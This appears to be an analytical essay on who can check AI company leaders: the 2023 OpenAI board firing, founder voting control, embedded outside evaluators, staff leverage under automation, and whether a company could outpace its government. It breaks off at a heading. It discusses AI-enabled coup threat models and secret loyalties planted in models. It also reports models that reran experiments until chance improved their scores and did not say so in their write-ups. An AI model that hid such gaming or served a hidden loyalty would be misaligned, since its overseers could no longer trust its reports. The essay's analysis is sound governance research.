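In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within five days. The directors had a clear legal right to remove him, but nearly all of the staff threatened to leave unless the board reversed its decision. Staff could make the same threat to a government that seized an AI company, or to a board that tried to restrain a chief executive whose company had a decisive lead.

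### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, answered to no shareholders and could replace the chief executive by a majority vote. Microsoft had a 49 percent stake in the subsidiary but no seat on the board.

OpenAI's board had six directors, including Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. On Friday, November 17, the other four removed Altman as chief executive. They were the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. The only reason they gave in OpenAI's announcement (2023) was that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They made the chief technology officer,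 Mira Murati, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman and expected him to stay on as an employee, but he quit the same day.

According to DeepLearning.AI's *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, the board told Microsoft about the firing shortly after it told Altman but told no other investors, and OpenAI's managers learned of it from the public announcement. Three senior researchers and dozens of other employees had resigned by the end of Friday. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a founder of the video site Twitch. By early Monday Microsoft had hired Altman to lead a new AI team, and Brockman was joining him (Michigan Public, 2023).

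On Monday OpenAI's employees circulated a letter telling the board that it was "incapable of overseeing" the company. By the end of the day 747 of the 770 employees had signed it, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. Personnel Today quotes them as saying that Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them. Murati and Sutskever both signed, though Sutskever had helped fire Altman three days earlier. Investors were also pressing the three remaining directors.

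Late on Tuesday the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former head of the software company Salesforce, and Lawrence Summers, a former treasury secretary. Altman regained his own board seat only in March 2024, after a law firm had reviewed the firing for the new board. The firm concluded that the old directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

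### Legal authority and a working company

The directors gave way because they would otherwise have been in charge of a company with almost no employees. No court had overruled them, and Microsoft had no vote. They could still choose who directed OpenAI's models, but Shear could not have done much with the 23 employees who had not signed the letter.

The directors may have been willing to accept that outcome. In their letter, staff alleged that the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). OpenAI's stated mission was to make sure that advanced AI benefits everyone, and a board might reasonably close a company that it thought was endangering that goal. The power to close the company gives a board a veto, even if it can't run the company itself.

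In this case the veto would have achieved little. Microsoft already ran OpenAI's models on its computers, had a license to use much of the technology, and was hiring the staff. If the board had let OpenAI collapse, most of the work would have continued at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority.

It is hard to tell how much of the failure was due to OpenAI's structure and how much to the way the directors handled the firing. They gave the staff no examples of what Altman had concealed, and they hadn't won over Microsoft or found a successor whom the employees would accept. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. A better-prepared board with evidence of serious misconduct might have won, but it would still have needed the support of much of the staff, at least until AI systems could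 do most of the employees' work.

### Who can remove the leaders now

Since the October 2025 restructuring, OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has been able to appoint and remove the for-profit company's directors. Those directors hire and fire the chief executive. The Foundation then owned about 26 percent of the company and Microsoft about 27 percent, but the Foundation's power over the board does not depend on the size of its stake. The Foundation has no shareholders, so its directors choose their own successors.

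The Foundation's independence is limited because most of its directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board when the new structure began. The main exception is the chair of its Safety and Security Committee, who sits only on the Foundation's board. The committee is made up of directors and can stop a release. Elon Musk, a co-founder who later left, sued over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, and a federal judge sent the case to a jury in 2026. The suit has not removed the Foundation, and its safety committee was still in place in November.

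Anthropic gives a similar power to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees who can choose a majority of the company's directors. The trustees, who include former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, own no shares in the company. The trust has never tried to remove a chief executive against the staff's wishes, so nobody knows whether it would do better than OpenAI's board did. A large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

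Anthropic has filed a confidential draft prospectus, which gives it the option of selling shares to the public. In August, Weinberg and Pau (2026) reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that the company was preparing shares with extra votes for its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the other founders, to protect them from outside shareholders. The terms were still secret on September 6, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The founders' extra votes might count toward the majority that can change the trust. If so, the founders could protect the trustees from impatient investors, or help weaken the trustees after a disagreement.

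At Google, Meta and SpaceX, the founders hold the decisive votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have slightly more than half of the votes in Alphabet, Google's parent company, through shares that carry ten votes each. Neither is chief executive, and neither has a majority alone. Google's main AI unit, DeepMind, spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021, so DeepMind's leaders answer to Alphabet's management.

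Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 percent of Meta but controls about 60 percent of its votes, according to *Elon Musk's Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026). Meta's directors could dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then replace them.

Musk has gone further at SpaceX, which acquired his AI company, xAI, in 2026. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) put his share of the votes at 85.1 percent. A group of pension funds calculated that he has 79 percent of the votes with 42 percent of the equity, in a letter described by Fortune (2026). He could keep his position with fewer votes, because only the holders of a special class of shares can remove him, and he controls that class. Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* points out that in an ordinary company with two classes of shares, the board still has the formal power to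 dismiss the chief executive.

The same class of shares elects a majority of SpaceX's directors, according to its *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus for its public share sale. In June, the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, complained that buyers of ordinary shares would have "little or no voice". Its letter, CII (2026), also cites a bylaw on arbitration and on where shareholders can sue. A shareholder who thought Musk was abusing his position might therefore struggle to get a public hearing in court.

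Musk's votes also matter to at least one competitor. Axios reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute. He therefore has custody of some of the computers Anthropic depends on, much as Microsoft did of OpenAI's in 2023.

Founders with this much control can resist investors who want a company to take more risks, which is the best argument for that control. But if a founder misused a decisive lead, no director or shareholder could stop them. Employees could still quit, though that may not be enough. At least half of xAI's twelve founders had left by February 2026 without weakening Musk's hold on the company. They left at different times and for different reasons, whereas OpenAI's staff threatened to leave together and join the same employer.

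### How a small group could take the lead for itself

Disputes over who can fire whom rest on the assumption that the board, the staff and the government know roughly what the company's best system is doing. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider how a few people might seize power over a country if those groups did not know this. The plotters would use AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons development and cyber offense. Davidson and his coauthors think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, and that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

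In the past, anyone who wanted to seize power needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials, who could refuse. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could do much of these people's work. Leaders could then rely on a workforce loyal to them personally rather than to the institution or the law.

They call another danger exclusive access, which means that only a few people can use the most powerful capabilities. This could happen if one company gets far ahead of the others, or if a few people inside the leading company keep its best system to themselves. If both happened, those few people would hold the lead. Suppose the chief executive of Larkfield, the imaginary company with the world's best AI, let only ten colleagues use its newest model and gave them most of the company's chips. The board would keep all its legal powers, but might not know that it had a reason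 to use them.

A secret loyalty is a hidden tendency in a model to serve one person's interests while it appears to serve its users normally. Someone with enough influence over training could plant one, and a model that helped build its successors might pass it on. The danger could then spread well beyond the company, because a government that bought the model would be relying on a system that somebody else could direct, even if the government had ownership and custody of its copy.

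A secret loyalty would be most useful to a group that lacked formal authority. A chief executive whom nobody can dismiss has less need for one, since the company's systems will follow their instructions anyway. So the voting rights that best protect against one of these dangers might do nothing about the other.

### The proposed safeguards and the objections

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to train their models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, including the companies' own executives. They also want independent teams to audit models, training data and code for secret loyalties, and companies to disclose how they use their compute and what their best models can do. Companies would share their strongest capabilities with several independent groups so that no one has exclusive access. Governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier and avoid merging the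 leading companies into a single project unless another danger made it necessary.

These safeguards would make a secret plot harder, because more people would have to take part or look away, but some conflict with other goals. The more groups can use a powerful system, the more likely it is that one of them misuses it or lets somebody steal it. A model that refuses some orders from the state also creates the problem that worried Judge Katsas in the Anthropic case, because a commander cannot be sure that it will refuse only illegal orders. The model would have to decide which side in a constitutional dispute was acting lawfully, and judges themselves disagree about that.

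Auditors might also miss a well-hidden loyalty. In a 2025 exercise, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only use the model as a customer would, and failed. The result is encouraging for auditors with good access, but these teams knew there was something to find, and nobody with power over the company was trying to obstruct them.

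Some critics doubt that a small group could stay in command of such capable AI. People who tried to seize power this way would have to give their systems a great deal of freedom, and would have few others to help supervise them. If the systems had goals of their own, the plotters might lose control of them. That outcome would also be worrying, and the plotters might not believe it could happen.

Another objection is that an AI company has no army, and even a superb strategist needs weapons, factories and people who obey. This makes a takeover by company leaders alone much less likely in the near future. The objection is weaker against a plot that includes a head of state or senior officers, who already command soldiers and would need the company mainly for its AI. A chief executive and a president who cooperated could also get around many of the checks that each provides on the other.

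### What the embedded evaluators can see and publish

Since October 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI have begun letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything that bears on them, so it shows evaluators the evidence and lets them publish their conclusions.

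Six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, now have what Anthropic calls employee-like access, with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to remove certain sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

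On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Such a speedup is one of the earliest signs an outsider could have of a growing lead. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but it disclosed in the study that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. That is a fair concern, but without the evidence, rivals, voters and perhaps officials have to take METR's word for much of the argument.

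METR used its freedom to disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR accepted Anthropic's judgment that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold for automated research.

Altman promised a similar level of access in September 2026, but OpenAI has granted less. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organizations in November. Six people from Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will spend four months at the company, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest training run of a certain kind. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly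 to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organizations but argues that the program falls well short of Altman's pledge.

The fourth organization, Transluce, is a nonprofit research group with six weeks to review how OpenAI tests its models for deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request, though Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Its team can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish any results about such models. This leaves a serious gap in outside oversight of exclusive access, because a small group that wanted to keep a lead for itself would use an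 internal model to do it.

The evaluators also have limited contact with employees. If someone OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who runs a safety research group and criticized the terms, said none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

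*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) described OpenAI's principles for assessors in September. They give the company time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it. This is sensible for a flaw that hackers could exploit. It would be much less helpful if an executive were misusing a model, because the executive might hear about the finding before anyone outside the company did.

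The programs also differ in purpose from the audits that Davidson and colleagues propose. Apollo is testing whether models might secretly work against their developers' intentions. A model that a senior developer had deliberately trained to be loyal to them would be carrying out that developer's intentions against everyone else's. Apollo's team might discover such a loyalty while examining training data, but detecting a plot would also require knowing who had used the best models and for what.

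Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and can take complaints about access directly to the committee. This may be the most useful term for OpenAI's directors, though the public will never see it in operation. The directors who fired Altman in 2023 had relied heavily on company executives for information. Their successors will have another source, and a committee that can stop a release. The evaluators cannot stop one themselves. Amodei could decide to delay training Anthropic's next model, as he announced in late November, but METR could only have tried to persuade him.

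## Whether staff can still refuse when AI does the research

OpenAI's staff got their chief executive back in 2023 by threatening to leave together, and the threat worked because the company could not run without them. AI companies are now trying to build systems that can do their researchers' work. A chief executive or a government with such systems might be able to carry out a plan that most of the staff opposed.

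### Project Maven and the letters of 2026

In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage and help find targets. Employees petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel it, writing that Google "should not be in the business of war" (Software Ethics Casebook). Nearly 4,000 people had signed by May. About a dozen resigned, which Gizmodo (2018) described as the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. On June 1 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told employees that the company would not renew the contract after it expired in 2019 (Common Dreams, 2018).

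A dozen resignations could not have stopped the work by themselves. Google's parent company had about 85,000 employees at the time, and only about 5 percent of them signed the petition. Google was probably more worried about its reputation among AI researchers, because they were scarce and its competitors wanted to hire them too. More than a thousand of these researchers signed a separate letter against the contract.

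In 2026 employees tried again, with less success. In late February, as the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic approached, staff at Google and OpenAI published a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking both companies to refuse what Anthropic had refused (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*). Nearly a thousand people eventually signed (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). In March more than 30 employees of the two companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*).

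OpenAI signed with the Pentagon anyway. At least one senior employee resigned and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman then apologized for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

Google's staff got even less. On April 27, more than 600 of them, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai to reject classified military work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They warned that AI systems "can centralize power" (Bloomberg, *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work*, 2026). Google signed the contract at 4 p.m. that day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

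In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Nolan (2026) interviewed two people who partly blamed automation. Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Project Maven, said that companies think AI may be able to replace engineers. A Google DeepMind researcher said that shrinking workforces make it harder to push back.

They may be right, but a lot else had changed since 2018. After Maven, Google shut down many of the internal mailing lists that staff had used to organize. By April 2026 several competitors had accepted the same terms, and Google had watched the Pentagon ban Anthropic for refusing them. The 600 people also signed a letter, which is a much smaller sacrifice than quitting, so Google never had to find out how it would manage without them.

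### A measure of staff leverage

Refusal has restrained leaders because few people know how to train the most advanced models, and much of what they know is not written down. A company that loses them all at once cannot replace them for months. The argument that AI will remove this restraint has four premises:

- To carry out any large plan, a company's leaders need a great deal of skilled work.
- Until now only people could do that work, so enough of them refusing together could stop it.
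- AI will be able to do nearly all of it.
- The AI systems will obey the leaders.

Maven and the OpenAI letter both fit the claim that leaders have depended on people. It is much less certain how much work AI can take over and whether it will obey.

A simple way to measure leverage is the share of output that a company loses if its staff walk out:

leverage = 1 − (output after the walkout ÷ output before it)

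Suppose AI does 80 percent of the research at Larkfield, the imaginary company with the world's best system, and can freely replace people. The researchers' leverage is the output Larkfield would lose if they left, which is 20 percent if they all leave and 10 percent if half do. If Larkfield had enough chips, it could make up even the full loss by running a quarter more AI work.

Now suppose AI still does 80 percent of the work, but every project needs one step that only people can do, such as deciding whether a surprising result is real. If everyone leaves, Larkfield cannot finish any project, so the staff's leverage is 100 percent. The share of the work AI does is therefore a poor measure of the staff's leverage unless we also know whether AI could do the rest.

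How easily AI can replace staff matters a great deal to a company trying to keep a lead. Say Larkfield is three months ahead of a rival moving at the same speed, and its staff walk out for three months. Larkfield is still 2.4 months ahead at the end if AI can replace them freely, but it has no lead left if every project needs them.

A partial walkout can fail even when people are essential. If Larkfield had 50 researchers who could each judge ten projects a month, but only enough chips for 100 projects, forty of them could leave and the remaining ten could still judge every project. The 23 employees who didn't sign the OpenAI letter could not have run that company in 2023, but 23 people might be enough to run a company whose AI did everything except the judging.

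### How much AI research still needs people

AI already writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that the vast majority of people he meets at these companies now code entirely through AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of their own. Agents therefore accounted for about 76 percent of all workdays, close to Larkfield's imaginary 80 percent.

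But an agent's workday may produce much less than a person's, and OpenAI's staff still choose the priorities and judge the results. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. The company also notes that a failure at any step can hold up the whole process. Its November figures were just as uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference (running finished models).

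The best evidence that AI can replace people comes from mathematics. In September Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved on paper in the 1990s. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, Tianyi Peng. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports 13 million lines of code and 29,500 intermediate theorems, so the agents did almost all the work by volume. But their early attempts failed because they lost track of the project, and they succeeded only after moving to a platform that Peng and his collaborators at Columbia University had designed to coordinate them. If Peng had quit the month before, the proof might not have been finished by September.

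By November, 1,000 agents had reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without the platform and without a researcher steering them, according to *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026). People had still given the agents a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from the September proof. But they did so before the run began, and staff who walk out cannot take back material they have already provided.

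Mathematics suits this kind of replacement unusually well because the goal is clear and a computer can check every step. Research on AI itself often has neither advantage. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain after Epoch adjusted for its slower training, and Anthropic's Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical runs until chance gave them a better score. Neither made this clear in its write-up, so Epoch's researchers had to check every result.

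*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness. Agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each, and the researchers who had written those papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents had dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours, and they responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of trying something else. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them, but a second model tested on one of the questions failed in much the same way.

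Choosing the research question may be even harder for AI. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an agent picked its own topics and finished five papers with no research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers roughly good enough for a workshop but not for a main conference, and scored them low on novelty.

Epoch also tests models on its own staff's everyday work. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of employees. In an earlier round, the best models had met 65 percent of the requirements. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) calls this "still a failed task" because a person has to find and fix the mistakes. By then, Epoch had dropped one task from the test, making simple charts, because a model could usually do it acceptably in one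 try.

The chart task suggests that staff will lose leverage in jumps. A person may have to check every piece of work while AI meets 65 or even 95 percent of the standard, and almost none of it soon afterwards. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates it. Staff leverage depends much more on the lowest of those ratings than on the average.

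In late 2026, research that needs new ideas looks closer to the case in which a walkout stops everything, while research whose results a computer can score is closer to the case in which staff can be freely replaced. I don't expect this to stay true for long. Kirgis and colleagues mostly used a model that several newer ones have since overtaken. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

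Even today, a research walkout would have two serious weaknesses. It would stop Larkfield from building its next model but not from using the current one, which mainly requires people to keep the data centers running. If the current model were already enough to dominate every rival, the researchers would have left too late. Leaders could also continue the research without anyone to check the results. They might waste months on methods that do not work, but a leader in a hurry might accept that risk or fail to see it.

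### Fewer staff, whistleblowers and models that refuse

Automation could also make the remaining staff more powerful. If all of Larkfield's research depended on the judgment of ten people, each of them would have far more leverage than any of the thousands who signed the Maven petition. Ten people could also agree to refuse more easily than thousands could. But the chief executive could choose all ten for their loyalty and pay them enough to keep it. And if they could do each other's jobs, two or three might be enough to keep the work going when the rest refused.

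A whistleblower with documents can go to a regulator or a newspaper alone, even if AI produces all of the company's output. A 2025 California law protects some safety staff at AI companies who report catastrophic risks. After a report, the outcome depends on whether somebody outside the company can act in time. A whistleblower also has to know what is happening, and a project with ten human members would have at most ten people who could report on it from the inside. The DeepMind researcher whom Nolan interviewed said that many Google employees were unaware of the Pentagon contract, even though people still did the work there.

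AI models might themselves refuse, contrary to the premise that they will obey. They already turn down some requests, including some from government users, as the judges in Anthropic's case complained. A refusal by a model would be more complete than any strike, because employees disagree with each other and some always stay, whereas copies of one model have the same training and would tend to respond the same way. The company would lose nearly all of its AI's work at once if they refused, but would face no dissenting minority slowing the work if they complied.

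Whoever directs a model's training can usually remove its refusals. Google's April contract commits it to adjusting its safety filters at the government's request, according to The Decoder. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, reads it as obliging Google to remove any technical safeguard that blocks a lawful use. For now, retraining a model requires staff, who could decline to do it, but the company might later give the job to AI. A model trained to resist illegal orders might refuse to weaken that resistance in its successor, but the company's leaders could use an older or downloaded model that is less likely to refuse.

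Employees who want such refusals to last would therefore have to secure them while the company still needs its staff, along with a rule that lets outsiders inspect later versions. Otherwise a chief executive could remove the refusals after those employees were gone.

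## Whether an AI company could outmaneuver its own government

If a company's staff could no longer stop its leaders, the host government would be the main check left on them. Some writers think a company with a large enough lead could escape that check too. The company would know what its AI systems could do before officials did, and the systems would improve faster than officials could decide how to respond. The systems would also help the company lobby and litigate. By the time the government wanted to act, its agencies might depend on the company's systems.

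*Will there be an AI hegemon?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a company would outmaneuver its government if it reached a self-sustaining level of power, which the essay calls "escape velocity", before the people it threatened could notice, coordinate and respond. According to the essay, anyone would be much less likely to succeed if the same change took ten years.

### What the company knows first

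A company trains and tests a model before anyone outside sees it, and may never release it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models used internally could give a company abilities that normally belong to states, such as advanced cyberweapons, without the democratic checks that states face. Governments have little oversight of internal use, so a company could move quickly and in secret. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* adds that the leading companies understand the technology better than regulators do, so a breakthrough might catch governments unprepared.

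The clearest example so far came in December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Any intelligence agency would want to learn of such weaknesses before its rivals did. The companies say they promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to make public and when. The government urged a faster move to newer encryption standards on December 2, three days before the companies published anything. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the companies and the administration then coordinated their statements to calm markets after a week of conflicting warnings.

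Both companies had the kind of secret the argument describes, and both took it to the government. This is good evidence of how they behave now, but weaker evidence of how a company with a decisive lead would behave. The two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, so neither could have counted on being the only one to know for long, as a company with no close rival could. Both also rely on vulnerable cryptography, which they plan to replace by the middle of 2027, so they had an ordinary business reason to want the problem fixed. Because they are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, outsiders cannot check how promptly they reported them.

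Knowing first also helps a company less if it doesn't understand what it has. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes the METR study of Anthropic from which the company removed much of the evidence. METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The removed evidence would not have settled the question, since METR noted that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Executives would find it hard to time a bid for power if they couldn't tell whether progress had sped up by 30% or tripled.

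Companies also disclose a lot voluntarily to attract customers, investors and recruits. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and that it was making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That gave officials who read the announcement 18 months' notice. They may also hear from a customer or a competitor, as they did from Amazon in June.

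### How fast capability grows and how fast the state decides

METR measures progress with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the horizon on METR's tasks, which are mostly software, was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models have since reached up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks. The length of any legal process can be converted into growth in task length:

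growth factor = 2^(months ÷ 3.6)

The Pentagon case took 206 days, or about 6.8 months, from Hegseth's formal determination to the appeals ruling. That is enough time for about 1.9 doublings in the length of tasks AI models can do, or a factor of 3.7. At that rate, a company whose best model could do 27-hour tasks at the start of the case would have one that could do 100-hour tasks by the end. The Commerce Department's order lasted only 18 days, in which task length would grow by a factor of about 1.1, from 27 hours to 30.

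The last column below assumes that automated AI research has made progress ten times as fast, so that the horizon doubles every 11 days.

| Government process | Time taken | Growth at the November 2026 pace | Growth at ten times that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's warning to the shutdown of both models | About 1 day | 1.01 | 1.07 |
| Commerce order to its withdrawal | 18 days | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Pentagon determination to appeals ruling | 206 days | 3.7 | Over 450,000 |

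The largest figure, which is not a forecast, would mean tasks that take a person about 6,000 years, and nobody knows what such a task would be. The 18-day figure is more useful because, at ten times the current pace, a company would gain almost as much while a short order was in force as it could have gained during the whole Pentagon case.

But the table makes the government look slower than it was. Officials got Anthropic's two best models taken offline in about a day, and one of the Pentagon's two designations stayed in force while the appeals court considered it. A slow court mainly hurts the side that needs it to change something, which for that designation was Anthropic. If a judge instead suspended an order immediately, as Judge Lin did with other measures in March, the government would be the one waiting, and the company could extend its lead during the appeal.

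### Why longer tasks are not power over a state

A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete half the time. That success rate is far too low for deceiving a government. If a plan had ten steps and each had an even chance of working, the whole plan would succeed about once in a thousand attempts, and one failure might be enough to alert the authorities.

METR's headline figure also comes from tasks whose answers a computer can check. Models do worse where success depends on judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Managing a dispute with a president, a judge and several federal agencies is much more like these tasks than like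 coding.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, so the timing example holds up fairly well. The horizons are much less certain, because a systematic error in the human completion times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

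*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts based on benchmarks with data OpenAI and Google had published about their own use of AI. One extrapolation implied that by September 2026 the best models could do tasks of almost 27 hours with 80 percent reliability. Naam's estimate from OpenAI's data was about 12 minutes, or 133 times shorter. Part of the gap may come from researchers giving agents tasks nobody could finish, and Anthropic, which has published less, may be further ahead. Even so, a company planning to outwit its government would be doing messy work like the work in OpenAI's and Google's data.

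A company's power over its government also depends on the government's own capabilities. If the government can use the same model, or one a few months older, a fourfold increase in the length of tasks the model can complete may not change the balance of power between them.

### Lobbying and litigation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI could help a company win over the people who govern it. In four experiments, 6,923 people discussed British policy questions or a charity by text with either an AI system or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the debaters moved people's views by 8.3 points on a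 100-point scale, and AI moved them by about 13.

AI was also better at persuading people to donate. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, while AI increased it by 21.

AI's advantage came largely from volume. AI wrote almost 300 words per message and replied in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human message length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practiced against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

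A company could use persuasive AI on voters more easily than on judges. Courts limit the length of briefs and hear both sides, which removes much of the advantage of producing a lot of text, and an opposing lawyer will look for false claims. In the experiments, nobody argued the other side, and the participants were survey volunteers talking to strangers. A senator has advisers, a voting record and donors to consider, so a few minutes of text might have much less effect.

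AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again, typically ten months later. By then, the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A company would have to repeat its message, which some companies could do because hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that companies could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. For example, a legislator's staff might use a company's model to analyze a bill that would regulate that company, and they might never notice if the model gave slightly weaker arguments for the bill.

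Anthropic had one of the world's most capable models throughout its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, but this didn't help it much. It won in one court and lost in another. The government can also use AI to write briefs, although if it has banned the best model, it has to use a weaker one.

### When officials depend on the company

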